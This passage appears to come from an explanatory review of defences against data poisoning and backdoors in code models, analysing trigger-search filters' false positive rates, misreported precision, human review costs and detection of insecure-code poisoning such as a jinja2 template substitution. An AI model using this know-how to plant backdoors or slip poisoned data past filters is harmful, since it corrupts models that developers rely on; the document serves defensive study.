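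Compiler settings also affect which samples compile. When Nepal and colleagues changed only the language-standard version, 1.8 to 2.7 times as many of the same patches compiled. About 64% of the failures in their study came from missing context or damaged data, not from the patches. In one group of failures, the function's return type had already been stripped from the dataset in at least 96% of cases. An absolute compile test would let all of these factors affect which samples are kept.

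### How much the two stages improve the filter

Yuan and colleagues tested the extra stages on the three attacks where KillBadCode had lost the most clean samples. The table gives the FPR before and after adding these stages, along with the running time. Recall was 100% in every test.

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Mixed) | 5.18% → 2.31% | 11.98% → 3.27% | 1.38% → 1.38% | 1.44% → 1.44% |
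| BNC (Grammar) | 14.88% → 2.04% | 12.39% → 4.52% | 4.69% → 3.99% | 2.67% → 2.02% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | 23.43% → 14.41% | 15.58% → 11.34% | 20.31% → 14.02% | 3.77% → 2.46% |
| Time | 20 → 25 min | 21 → 27 min | 43 → 55 min | 5 → 8 min |

The FPR fell most, by 86%, in defect detection with dead code that varies between samples. Renamed variables remain the hardest case. After both stages, DetBadCode still flagged 14.41% of the clean functions in Devign. Common pieces of names are again a likely cause. If `init` stays on the list, a clean name such as `buffer_init` will seem to have a removable suffix.

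The gains are smaller in code search and code repair, and there are none for BadCode (Mixed). Yuan and colleagues' formula for token-label analysis compares label 0 with label 1. Code search and code repair don't have two labels to compare, and Yuan and colleagues don't describe how they adapted the formula.

The text accompanying these results gives the drop in FPR for BadCode (Fixed) in defect detection as 3.81% to 2.31%, but in the table, 2.31% is the result for BadCode (Mixed), which started at 5.18%. The same mix-up affects the published average of 14.04% for KillBadCode, which is correct only with 3.81% and becomes 14.50% with 5.18%. The average for DetBadCode is 6.25% either way, so the improvement is slightly larger than reported.

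### Which stage does the work?

An ablation study removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Yuan and colleagues ran DetBadCode with neither stage, with each stage alone, and with both. These are the FPRs from their ablation table, with the rows renamed to show which stages were active:

| Task | Stages used | BadCode (Mixed) | BNC (Grammar) | CodePoisoner (Variable) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
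| Defect detection | Neither | 5.18% | 14.88% | 23.43% | 20 min |
| | Removability check | 5.18% | 12.31% | 21.79% | 23 min |
| | Token-label analysis | 2.65% | 7.77% | 17.79% | 22 min |
| | Both | 2.13% | 2.04% | 14.41% | 25 min |
| Clone detection | Neither | 11.98% | 12.39% | 15.58% | 21 min |
| | Removability check | 11.98% | 11.07% | 14.53% | 23 min |
| | Token-label analysis | 3.27% | 5.82% | 12.34% | 22 min |
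| | Both | 3.27% | 4.52% | 11.34% | 27 min |

The paper labels the BadCode column "Fixed", but the figures for KillBadCode match its earlier results for BadCode (Mixed). The 2.13% is probably a misprint of 2.31%, the value in the table of gains, because only 2.31% agrees with the printed average.

Token-label analysis is more useful than the removability check. For varied dead code in defect detection, it lowers the false positive rate from 14.88% to 7.77% on its own, while the removability check lowers it only to 12.31%.

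The paper attributes some of these reductions to the wrong stage. It states that token-label analysis lowered the FPR by 17.27% for varied dead code and 7.00% for renamed variables, but the table lists those reductions, from 14.88% to 12.31% and from 23.43% to 21.79%, under the removability check. It then attributes reductions of 36.88% and 18.36% to the program analysis. These match the differences between the two middle rows, from 12.31% to 7.77% and from 21.79% to 17.79%. The paper seems to have calculated them as if the rows were stages added one after another, although the table presents them as separate tests. Compared with KillBadCode, token-label analysis alone reduced the FPR by 48% and 24%. The table supports the paper's conclusion that token-label analysis contributes much more.

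In defect detection, the removability check works much better after token-label analysis than alone. With varied dead code, it rescued 17% of the wrongly flagged clean functions when it was applied to all ten candidates. After token-label analysis had shortened the list, it rescued 74% of the wrongly flagged functions that remained.

The decision rule may explain this. A clean sample survives only if every candidate in it is essential, so each extra candidate makes the sample more likely to be deleted. If each candidate independently has a 50% chance of being removable, a clean sample with one candidate survives half the time, and a clean sample with three survives one time in eight.

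The effect is weaker in clone detection. The removability check lowered the FPR for varied dead code by 1.32 percentage points when used alone and by 1.30 points when used after token-label analysis. It rescued a larger share of the wrongly flagged clean samples in the second case only because fewer of them remained.

The weakest results are for BadCode, the attack behind the `get_credential_rb` example. Used alone, the removability check didn't change the FPR in either task. Used after token-label analysis, it kept a few clean samples that had been flagged in defect detection, but didn't change the FPR in clone detection, which has about 89,000 clean samples. If the check protected functions that use a trigger token for a legitimate reason, as in `open(path, "rb")`, the FPR should drop at least slightly in a dataset of that size.

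The lack of improvement would make sense if the software follows the pseudocode and decides once for each token. A BadCode trigger is removable in the poisoned samples, so it would stay on the list, and the filter would delete every clean sample that contains it. A sample-by-sample check could also produce these results if the trigger tokens occur in clean Java code mainly as removable parts of names. The published figures fit both explanations, but a defender could test which is right by running the released code on a few clean functions that contain `"rb"` as a file mode.

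## How many clean samples are lost, and does it matter?

Almost every sample in a poisoned dataset is clean, so a filter with a low false positive rate (FPR) can still delete more clean samples than poisoned ones. In published tests, models trained on the filtered data performed nearly as well on average as before. But those tests are too coarse to detect small drops in performance, and a large drop on one kind of code may barely change the average.

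### From rates to counts

At a 1% poisoning rate, Devign's 21,854 training samples include about 219 poisoned functions and 21,635 clean ones. The table combines these counts with the FPRs that Yuan and colleagues report. Recall was 100% in every case, so both filters also delete all 219 poisoned functions.

| Attack | Filter | FPR | Clean functions deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Mixed) | KillBadCode | 5.18% | 1,121 | 16% |
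| | DetBadCode | 2.31% | 500 | 30% |
| BNC (Grammar) | KillBadCode | 14.88% | 3,219 | 6% |
| | DetBadCode | 2.04% | 441 | 33% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | KillBadCode | 23.43% | 5,069 | 4% |
| | DetBadCode | 14.41% | 3,118 | 7% |

When the attack inserts varied dead code, KillBadCode deletes about 15 clean functions for every poisoned one, and DetBadCode deletes two. When the attack renames variables, DetBadCode deletes 14. On code search, DetBadCode deletes 14.02% of the clean samples under the renaming attack. That is about 35,000 Python functions, more than the whole Devign training set, to remove 2,518 poisoned ones.

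### Why the printed precision is too high

Precision depends on the poisoning rate $\pi$, the recall $R$ and the false positive rate $F$. In a dataset of $N$ samples, $\pi N$ are poisoned and the filter flags $\pi R N$ of them. It also flags $(1-\pi)FN$ clean samples. $N$ cancels from the ratio:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

For BadCode (Fixed) on Devign, KillBadCode had 100% recall and an FPR of 3.81%. At a 1% poisoning rate, its precision should be

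$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0381} \approx 21\%$$

Sun and colleagues report a precision of 96.42%. The formula gives almost the same value, 96.3%, if half the samples are poisoned. In 16 of the 20 tests, the reported precision for KillBadCode is within 0.3 percentage points of what the formula gives for an even mix. They probably calculated precision as if half the samples were poisoned, although they describe the datasets as 1% poisoned. The F1 scores in the same table have the same problem.

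The precision figures aren't comparable between methods either. For ONION on the same data, the table lists 35.02% recall, a 67.64% FPR and 9.41% precision, which are consistent only if about one sample in six is poisoned.

The results for BadCode (Fixed) in code repair can't be right, because they pair 100% precision with an FPR of 0.53%, and a filter that flags any clean samples can't have perfect precision. The FPR is also uncertain, because other tables in the paper give 1.53% and 1.25% for what seems to be the same setup. KillBadCode deleted between about 245 and 707 clean samples, depending on which FPR is right.

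Sun and colleagues also tested this attack at higher poisoning rates. The FPRs below are theirs, and the other columns follow from them.

| Poisoning rate | FPR | Clean samples deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 578 | 45% |
| 5% | 1.80% | 798 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.35% | 987 | 83% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 1,459 | 94% |

As the poisoning rate rises, the filter deletes more clean samples, but its precision improves because there are more poisoned samples to find. If the FPR stayed at 1.25% with only 0.1% of the samples poisoned, precision would be about 7%. On a dataset with no poison, precision would be zero, however few samples the filter deleted. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't predict precision from a published figure, but can use the FPR to estimate how many clean samples the filter will delete.

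### CodeDetector's conflicting figures

CodeDetector, which looks for tokens that damage a trained model's predictions, has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues reported a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 1.0 for renamed identifiers in 2022, with 2% of the samples poisoned. Rearranging the formula gives the FPR that these figures imply:

$$F = \frac{\pi R\,(1-\text{precision})}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.106}{0.98 \times 0.894} \approx 0.24\%$$

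The 2024 journal version of the paper gives an FPR of 9.6% for renamed identifiers, which is 40 times as high. On a dataset the size of Devign, this would increase the number of clean functions lost from about 50 to about 2,060. At a 2% poisoning rate, it would also reduce precision from 89% to about 18%.

The 2022 table seems to describe data that was 2% poisoned, so an even mix of clean and poisoned samples doesn't explain this conflict. The table gives ONION a precision of 0.021 and a recall of 0.561 on the same attack. At a 2% poisoning rate, those figures imply an FPR of about 53%, which is plausible for ONION. In an even mix, they would imply an FPR far above 100%, which is impossible.

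Another 2022 result suggests that the very low FPRs are wrong. When the trigger was `cf`, CodeDetector's precision was 99.5%, which implies that it deleted only about 0.01% of the clean samples. But CodeDetector deletes every sample that contains a flagged token, and Li and colleagues found the trigger in 2.67% of a separate set of clean samples. If the trigger were similarly common in the clean training samples, precision would have been about 43%.

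Li and colleagues' explanation of these losses is also more consistent with a higher FPR. CodeDetector flags pieces of a trigger's name, and a common piece like `init` could easily occur in several percent of clean functions.

### Setting the thresholds

Each filter has a setting that trades lost clean samples against missed poisoned ones.

| Filter or stage | Setting | Values tested | Chosen value | Effect of a stricter filter |
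|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeDetector | $t$, the drop in performance that marks a token as a trigger | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 | A lower $t$ flags more ordinary tokens |
| KillBadCode | $k$, the number of tokens it treats as triggers | 5 to 25 | 10 | A higher $k$ flags more ordinary tokens |
| DetBadCode's token-label analysis | $Z$, the label skew that a candidate token needs | 1 to 5 | 3 | A lower $Z$ keeps more ordinary tokens on the list |

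Li and colleagues set $t$ to 0.3 because that value gave the highest F1 score. But F1 gives a missed poisoned sample the same weight as a lost clean one, which makes it a poor fit for this problem. On Devign, a filter that finds all 219 poisoned functions and deletes 441 clean ones has an F1 of 50%. A hypothetical filter that finds only 110 poisoned functions and deletes 50 clean ones has an F1 of 58%, even though it leaves 109 poisoned functions in the training data, which may be enough for a backdoor.

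Recall stopped improving at $k = 10$, but the best $k$ depends on the attack. BadCode (Mixed) uses five trigger tokens, so a list of five could include them all only if it contained no ordinary tokens. A list of ten leaves some room for error but loses more clean samples when the attacker uses only one token.

Setting $Z$ too high can do more harm than setting it too low. If $Z$ is too low, an ordinary token stays on the list and the defender loses some clean samples, though the removability check may still rescue a few. If it's too high and the attack relies on one token, the filter drops that token and keeps every poisoned sample. Average recall can therefore fall gradually even when the defense fails completely against some attacks. A defender who is unsure about the setting should choose a lower $Z$ and accept losing more clean samples.

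With spectral signatures, a defender can decide in advance how much data to delete, as Le and colleagues did. On Devign with 1% poisoning, removing 10% means deleting 2,185 functions. Even if those included every poisoned function, the FPR would be 9.1%. The limit prevents a loss as large as KillBadCode's 23.43%, but it also guarantees losing about 2,000 clean functions when the data contains little poison.

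### Performance after filtering

To see whether these losses matter, Sun and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clean data, poisoned data and data filtered by KillBadCode. The table shows CodeBERT's performance on normal inputs, averaged over five attacks.

| Task | Measure | Clean data | Poisoned data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Accuracy | 63.50% | 61.90% | 61.65% |
| Clone detection | F1 | 98.71% | 98.20% | 97.93% |
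| Code search | MRR | 81.46 | 80.22 | 80.06 |
| Code repair | BLEU | 78.42 | 77.63 | 77.36 |

MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, is high when the right function appears near the top of the search results. BLEU measures how closely the repaired code matches the correct version.

Filtering removed most of the backdoor's effect. In defect detection and clone detection, it brought the attack success rate close to that of a model trained on clean data. In code search, the average rank of triggered code fell from the top 5% of results to the middle. Filtering lowered normal performance by less than 0.3 points compared with the poisoned models. But the filtered models remained 0.8 to 1.9 points below the models trained on clean data, so removing the false labels didn't restore the performance lost to poisoning.

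Yuan and colleagues reprint these results under the name DetBadCode. DetBadCode deletes only some of the samples that KillBadCode would, so it should usually affect normal performance no more than KillBadCode does.

Results were similar for StarCoder-1B, a newer code model, on defect detection. Its accuracy was 61.97% when trained on clean data and 61.26% when trained on filtered data. Filtering lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.14% to 57.36%, close to the 57.79% for StarCoder trained on clean data, which labelled more than half of the triggered functions "non-defective" even without a backdoor.

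### How much a small change means

The defect detection test is too small to measure a change of 0.25 points. It has 2,732 functions, so 0.25 points is about seven of them. For a model with 63.5% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test functions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.635 \times 0.365}{2{,}732}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Training results also vary from one experiment to the next. CodeBERT trained on clean Devign data scored 63.50% in Sun and colleagues' tests, 63.07% in Li and colleagues' and 61.3% in Chen and colleagues'. When Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of a code summarization dataset, BLEU on clean inputs rose from 17.69 to 18.69 with a fixed trigger and fell to 16.5 with varied dead code.

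A small drop in accuracy matters more in defect detection than it seems to. A model that labels every function "non-defective" would be right about 54% of the time, and CodeBERT's 63.5% is only about 9.5 points better. The 1.85-point drop between the clean and filtered models is about a fifth of that margin.

The results for each attack don't clearly show that models performed worse when more clean samples were removed from their training data. We would expect that pattern if losing clean samples did serious harm.

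| Attack | Devign: clean functions deleted | Accuracy | BigCloneBench: clean pairs deleted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Fixed) | 824 | 62.00% | 2,230 | 98.39% |
| BadCode (Mixed) | 1,121 | 60.00% | 10,686 | 97.20% |
| BNC (Fixed) | 656 | 61.16% | 2,551 | 98.53% |
| BNC (Grammar) | 3,219 | 63.12% | 11,052 | 97.31% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | 5,069 | 61.96% | 13,898 | 98.23% |

On Devign, the model with the highest accuracy had lost 3,219 clean functions from its training data. In clone detection, two of the three models that lost more than 10,000 clean pairs scored about a point lower than the models that lost few. The lost pairs could be the reason, since the test set has 41,514 pairs and random variation in which pairs were chosen would make a smaller difference. But the model that lost the most pairs did almost as well as those that lost few.

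These experiments also lack a useful control. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) studied defences that repair poisoned image classifiers, and argued that the drop in a poisoned model's accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy the defence itself removes. They applied each defence to a "twin" model, trained in the same way but with almost no poison. Seven of the eight defences in their main comparison lowered the twin's accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth often destroyed the model.

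The equivalent test for a dataset filter is to run it on unpoisoned data, train a model on the remaining samples and compare it with a model trained on the full dataset. A defender could also train a model after deleting the same number of samples at random. This would show whether removing the samples the filter chose harms the model more than removing random ones.

Chen and colleagues ran something close to the first of these tests when they applied KillBadCode to datasets with no planted trigger and trained three models for each task. In code search, MRR fell for all three models, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. In code summarization, BLEU fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points for all three. Such consistent declines suggest that the filter itself slightly lowers performance. In defect detection, accuracy rose by 3.3 and 5.1 points for two models and fell by 0.7 for the third. Deleting clean data is unlikely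 to add five points, so these changes probably reflect the instability of the Devign test more than the effect of the filter.

### What an average can hide

The filter's deletions are concentrated in code that contains particular tokens. If `rb` is on KillBadCode's list, the filter deletes every clean Python function that opens a file in `"rb"` mode, and the model has to handle this idiom without any training examples of it. Deleting 1% of the data at random would leave about 99% of those functions in place.

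Losing clean samples could harm the model while barely changing its average accuracy. Suppose 2% of the Devign test functions, or about 55, use one library, and the filter has deleted every training function that uses it. If accuracy on those 55 functions falls from 63.5% to 50%, the model does no better on them than random guessing, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.27 points. That is about the same as the average difference between the poisoned and filtered models.

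In code search, the lost idiom could be closely related to the attacker's target. The attack in these tests affects queries that contain "file", and functions that open binary files are good answers to some of those queries. A defender could check for this damage by measuring performance separately on test samples that contain a flagged token. Sun et al. and Yuan et al. report only overall performance for each task.

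DetBadCode's token-label analysis could also change the balance of labels. It keeps candidate tokens that are more common under one label, so the clean functions it deletes may come mostly from that label. In the most extreme case, if all 3,118 clean functions deleted under the renamed-variable attack were "non-defective", that label's share of clean functions would fall from 54% to 46%. The real shift should be smaller, and a defender can measure it by counting the labels before and after filtering.

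### Removing the trigger instead of the sample

Deleting only the flagged tokens would avoid these losses, but the poisoned samples would keep their false labels, leaving up to 219 mislabelled functions in Devign.

The problem is worse in code repair, where the target output is a malicious program. If the filter removes the trigger but keeps this output, about 467 samples will pair ordinary buggy code with the malicious program. A model trained on them might learn to produce that program without any trigger.

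Sun and colleagues suggest rechecking the flagged samples with a second model:

1. Run the filter and set the flagged samples aside.
2. Train a model on the remaining data.
3. Use that model to predict the label of each flagged sample.
4. Return the sample to the dataset if the prediction matches its label. Delete it if it doesn't.

If the filter has found all the poisoned samples, the new model hasn't learned the backdoor. It should then predict "defective" for a vulnerable function that contains a trigger and is falsely labeled "non-defective", and the mismatch between prediction and label identifies the sample as poisoned. Sun and colleagues report that this check lowered the false positive rate on all four tasks, but they give no figures and don't report its effect on recall.

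Their other results allow a rough estimate. The model's accuracy on normal inputs approximates the share of clean samples it would return. Its ASR, which measures how often the model gives the attacker's label to triggered code, approximates the share of poisoned samples it would return by mistake. The table uses the results for varied dead code after KillBadCode, on the assumption that the clone detector labels 97% of the clean pairs correctly.

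| | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples flagged | 3,219 | 11,052 |
| Clean samples returned | 2,032 | 10,720 |
| Clean samples still deleted | 1,187 | 332 |
| Poisoned samples flagged | 219 | 901 |
| Poisoned samples returned | 49 | 47 |

In clone detection, the recheck would recover nearly all the clean pairs and still remove 95% of the poisoned ones. In defect detection, it would recover fewer than two thirds of the clean functions, and recall would fall from 100% to about 78%. The 49 poisoned functions it would let back in might restore the backdoor, since ten poisoned samples were sometimes enough in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

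These estimates may be optimistic for clean samples, because the second model was trained on no code that contains the flagged tokens. The recheck also favours easy samples, so a correctly labelled function that is difficult for the model stays out of the dataset, even though it may be among the more useful for training.

The recheck is less worthwhile after DetBadCode, which has already recovered many clean samples. With varied dead code on Devign, DetBadCode flags only 441 clean functions. The second model would return about 280 of them along with the same 49 poisoned functions. That is about six clean functions for each poisoned one, compared with about 41 after KillBadCode.

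Code repair needs a different rule because a model rarely reproduces the stored answer exactly. In Li and colleagues' tests, CodeBERT did so for only 15.38% of samples, so a rule that requires an exact match would delete most of the clean samples it was meant to keep. Checking how similar the model's output is to the stored answer would work better, since the attacker's program is very different from a normal repair.

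The recheck also takes longer than the filter, because the defender has to train a full code model. If the defender planned to train that model anyway, the recheck adds little extra work, but using the samples it returns means training again.

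## When should people review samples, and when should software decide?

Reading a whole training set takes too long, and programmers who looked for poisoned samples without knowing what to look for missed most of those with subtle triggers. They did much better once they had something specific to look for. Trigger search can narrow the search to a few suspicious tokens, so reviewers can judge those instead of thousands of samples.

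### The cost of reading everything

Li and colleagues describe a developer who has collected 500,000 samples and must review them by hand. They don't estimate how long this would take, but in a separate experiment they gave people about 30 seconds per sample. At that speed, the review takes

$$500{,}000 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 15{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 4{,}170 \text{ hours}$$

That is about two years of full-time work, or four if two people read each sample. One person would need 389 hours to read the 46,680 samples in Bugs2Fix, while CodeDetector took 1 hour and 8 minutes.

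A reviewer can skim a function for odd code in thirty seconds, but can rarely decide in that time whether the function is vulnerable. These estimates therefore cover searching for triggers but not checking the labels.

### What reviewers notice

In Li and colleagues' experiment, ten computer science students rated 600 samples, of which 100 were clean. Two students rated each sample for naturalness and counted its abnormal lines. The naturalness scale started at −1 for very abnormal code. (Its top was probably 1, although the paper also gives 2.)

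| Samples | Naturalness | Abnormal lines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.852 | 1.41 |
| Renamed identifiers | 0.836 | 1.49 |
| Expressions in place of constants | 0.833 | 1.56 |
| Snippets from a language model | 0.798 | 1.63 |
| Dead code | 0.747 | 1.83 |
| The stray word `cf` | 0.543 | 2.56 |

The students found more than one abnormal line in the average clean sample, so looking odd is a poor reason to delete a sample. Adding dead code raised that average by only 0.42 lines. If the students judged the other lines the same way with and without the dead code, they noticed the added statement in fewer than half of the samples. But they were rating how natural the code looked and hadn't been asked to identify poisoned samples.

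*Backdooring Neural Code Search* reports a test of whether people can spot poisoned functions. Six computer science undergraduates worked in two groups of three, one briefed on backdoors in image models and the other on backdoors in text models. For each attack, they judged 100 functions, 25 of them poisoned, and each group decided by majority vote. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

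| Trigger | Group briefed on | Poisoned functions found (of 25) | Clean functions flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied dead code | Images | 23 | 5 |
| | Text | 25 | 1 |
| BadCode (Fixed) | Images | 8 | 11 |
| | Text | 10 | 8 |
| BadCode (Mixed) | Images | 8 | 13 |
| | Text | 10 | 11 |

Both groups found nearly all the dead code but missed most of the altered names. They did no better at finding BadCode (Fixed) than BadCode (Mixed), even though all 25 poisoned functions in the fixed version contain the same token, so anyone who recognised it could have found them all. On BadCode, the students agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so a second student would often have disagreed with the first.

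The job was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because a quarter of the functions were poisoned. At a 1% poisoning rate, the better group would flag about 26 clean functions for each poisoned one, based on its results on BadCode (Fixed).

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) recruited three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience. Each engineer searched three sets of 375 samples from training data that was 5% poisoned. The engineers knew what a backdoor was but not what the triggers looked like. The adaptive triggers were spread over several places in the code and differed from sample to sample.

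| Trigger | Poisoned samples found | Average time | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 44 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Varied dead code | 88.89% | 67 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Adaptive | 4.45% | 126 minutes | 20 seconds |

The engineers spent the most time on the adaptive triggers and found almost none. One of them said he saw no common pattern and ended up marking messy code as poisoned. The paper gives false positive rates of 95% to 100% for this set. Under the usual definition, the engineers would have had to flag nearly every clean sample, which can't be right. The figures make more sense as the share of flagged samples that were clean, so that an engineer who flagged 20 samples and got one right would score 95%.

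A smaller study in *SABER* (2024) also found that some poisoned samples take longer to review. Three graduate students spent an average of 21 minutes reviewing samples from the paper's own attack, compared with about 14 and 10 minutes for two older attacks.

Three to six participants are too few to measure detection rates precisely, but both studies that tested dead code found that most reviewers can spot it if they know someone may have planted it.

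### From one find to the rest

The engineers worked quickly when the triggers were fixed because they didn't have to read everything. One noticed an exception-handling statement he had already seen in other samples, so he searched for it in his code editor and found the remaining poisoned samples.

With varied dead code, another engineer recognised some suspicious snippets, but searching for them didn't turn up the others, so he had to read the code again. On Devign with 219 poisoned functions, one confirmed find would lead to very different numbers of poisoned samples:

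- **The same line of dead code in every sample:** a search for the line finds all 219.
- **BadCode (Mixed):** a search for `rb` finds about 44, because the attack divides the samples among five tokens.
- **Varied dead code:** a search for the whole line may find only the original sample. Searching for a piece of it, such as `exp(`, may find a few more.

The length of the trigger also matters. A whole line of dead code is unlikely to appear in clean functions, but `rb` appears in ordinary code that opens binary files, so a person still has to check the matches for it.

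Reviewers can only notice repetition if they see several poisoned samples. A random set of 375 samples contains about 19 poisoned ones at a 5% poisoning rate and about four at 1%. At 0.1%, it probably contains none. A reviewer would have to read about 300 samples at a 1% rate, or 3,000 at 0.1%, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned sample, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

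When a text search fails, the sample's origin may help. If the dataset records which project each function came from, the reviewer can read everything else from the sample's project. This would suit the attack Wang and colleagues considered, in which one compromised project supplies all 20 poisoned functions.

### Dividing the work on Devign

The table gives one reviewer's estimated time on Devign's 21,854 training samples, at 30 seconds per sample. The flagged samples are those that DetBadCode would delete at a 1% poisoning rate. The figure of 20 examples shown per token is an assumption.

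| What the person reads | Functions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample | 21,854 | 182 |
| Flagged samples, renamed variables | 3,337 | 28 |
| Flagged samples, varied dead code | 660 | 5.5 |
| Ten candidate tokens, 20 examples of each | 200 | 1.7 |
| 100 of the clean reference functions | 100 | 0.8 |
| All 2,000 reference functions | 2,000 | 17 |

People who review flagged samples can rescue the clean ones, but they can also put poisoned ones back. With BadCode (Mixed), DetBadCode flags all 219 poisoned functions and about 500 clean ones. If reviewers recognised only 32% to 40% of the poisoned functions, as the students did, they would put back 131 to 149 of them. Highlighting the suspicious token should help, but it is safer to delete a flagged sample unless the reviewer can explain why the token belongs there. With varied dead code, reviewers who did as well as the students would put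 back at most 18 poisoned functions.

Judging tokens is quicker than judging samples and gives the reviewer more context. Suppose the BadCode (Fixed) attack has made `rb` a candidate trigger. The token appears in all 219 poisoned functions, while KillBadCode's whole list of ten tokens matches only 824 clean ones. At least a fifth of the functions containing `rb` are therefore poisoned, and 20 random examples should include four or more. In those, the reviewer would see `rb` attached to unrelated names, always with the label "non-defective". If poisoned functions make up a smaller share of the matches, the reviewer should instead see the examples where deleting the token lowered cross-entropy the most.

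Reviewing a fixed number of suspected trigger tokens also doesn't take longer as the dataset grows. On CodeSearchNet, reading the samples that DetBadCode flags under the renaming attack would take about 310 hours, while reviewing ten tokens would still take less than two. But if reviewers dismiss the only real trigger, every poisoned sample goes back into the dataset. Two people should therefore agree before removing a token from the list. None of the user studies tested this kind of review, so its accuracy is unknown.

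The reference code needs the most careful reading. Yuan and colleagues suggest spot checks, but ten poisoned functions among the 2,000 are enough to disable the trigger search. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, a reviewer has to read about 520 functions, which takes more than four hours, and the reviewer could still fail to recognise the poison. Reading all 2,000 takes 17 hours, but the defender can reuse the verified code for other datasets in the same language.

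### Showing the reviewer one line

A reviewer can work faster if software points to the suspicious part of a function. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, do this with a method called OSeqL. It removes parts of an input to see which ones the model depends on:

1. Run the suspect model on the function and record its label and score.
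2. Remove one line, run the model again and put the line back. Repeat for every line.
3. Look for lines whose removal gives an unusual score and changes the label.
4. Report the line whose removal changes the score the most. If no line qualifies, treat the function as free of triggers.
5. Have a person check the reported line, for example to see whether it is dead code.

A poisoned CodeBERT model labeled one vulnerable function from Devign "safe" because of the line `int capacity = 5333;`. Removing that line changed the label to "vulnerable", and no other removal gave an unusual score. The reviewer then only has to check whether anything uses `capacity`.

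OSeqL identified the trigger in more than 90% of poisoned inputs for all five models tested, and in 100% for three of them. Its average F1 score was 77.5%. With recall close to 100%, that corresponds to a precision of about 63%, so over a third of the reported inputs were probably clean. Such false positives are hard to avoid because some ordinary lines also decide the label. For instance, removing a null-pointer check can make a safe function look vulnerable.

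Hussain and colleagues designed OSeqL to screen inputs to a finished model. A defender could also train a model on the suspect dataset and run OSeqL on the training samples, though a 40-line function would need 41 model runs. OSeqL tests each function separately, so it has an advantage over text search when dead code varies between samples. But it removes only one line at a time, so if the trigger is a variable name that appears on five lines, removing one of them leaves four copies, and the label may not change.

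### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read an entire dataset for less than any human reviewer would charge. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.33 to have one compare 500 files with a known example of bad code. At that rate, 500,000 samples of similar length would cost about $330.

Missed files are a bigger problem than price. Gao and colleagues tested detection on poisoned files that train a code completion model to suggest insecure code. A language model that wasn't given such an example missed 62% to 89% of them, depending on the attack. CodeQL, a tool that searches for known security flaws, missed 47% to 100%.

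Training a classifier to review samples may not help either. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a CodeBERT classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Adjusting its threshold to catch more poisoned code also made it flag too much clean code. In the same study, CodeQL gave the same alerts for the clean and poisoned versions.

The language model did far better in Gao and colleagues' system, CodeTracer, which starts from one insecure completion that a user has reported. The language model describes the flaw and lists ways to disguise it. The system then retrieves the 500 training files most similar to the bad code, and the language model decides whether each contains the same flaw. Across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and took about 47 seconds per report. Without the description of the flaw, it missed 31% to 51% in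 tests on one of the three kinds.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. That is less than 0.1%, but most of the attacks used only 20 poisoned files, so most of the flagged files were clean. In one test it flagged 40 clean files along with the 20 poisoned ones. A person could read all 60 in about half an hour if the files were as short as the samples in Li and colleagues' experiment.

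Gao and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than current models. Newer models may miss fewer poisoned files when they aren't told what to look for, so the 62% to 89% range is probably out of date.

An attacker could invent a report to get innocent training data removed, so people still have to check the reports. Gao and colleagues recommend a brief review. CodeTracer also can't start until a trained model has produced harmful output. Before training, a defender could instead give the language model a poisoned sample that trigger search found and a person confirmed. The model might then recognise variations that a text search would miss, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

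## Do these methods work on data for models that write code?

Most results so far come from tasks with two labels, such as "defective" and "non-defective". A model that writes code learns from samples whose answer is a program, which makes some of the earlier checks hard to apply. Three newer methods don't need labels. DePA looks for lines that don't fit, DeCoMa looks for pairs of code elements that occur together too often, and CodeScan looks for insecure code in a trained model's output. Each works in some tests, but DePA and DeCoMa flag many clean samples, and CodeScan can't identify which samples to delete.

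### When the answer is a program

Token-label analysis compares how often a token occurs under each label. In code generation, almost every sample has a different answer, so there are no groups to compare. The code repair tests of KillBadCode and DetBadCode avoid the hardest version of this problem because all of the roughly 467 poisoned samples have the same malicious program as their answer. A defender could find them just by counting repeated answers.

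An attacker can instead make the model write insecure code that looks normal. For example, a Python web application can build a page safely with `render_template()`. The call `jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()` does the same job but skips a built-in protection, so an attacker may be able to run scripts in a visitor's browser. If the attacker replaces the first call with the second and leaves the task description alone, the sample has no trigger, and the harmful part is in the answer. The removability check would probably keep this sample, because the function no longer returns a page without the insecure call.

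*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested defences against this kind of attack on a small dataset of 1,610 pairs of descriptions and Python code. Spectral signatures and activation clustering failed to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones in any of three models. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known insecure patterns, missed some poisoned samples and flagged some clean ones. A practical advantage of Semgrep for this data is that it works on short snippets that don't compile.

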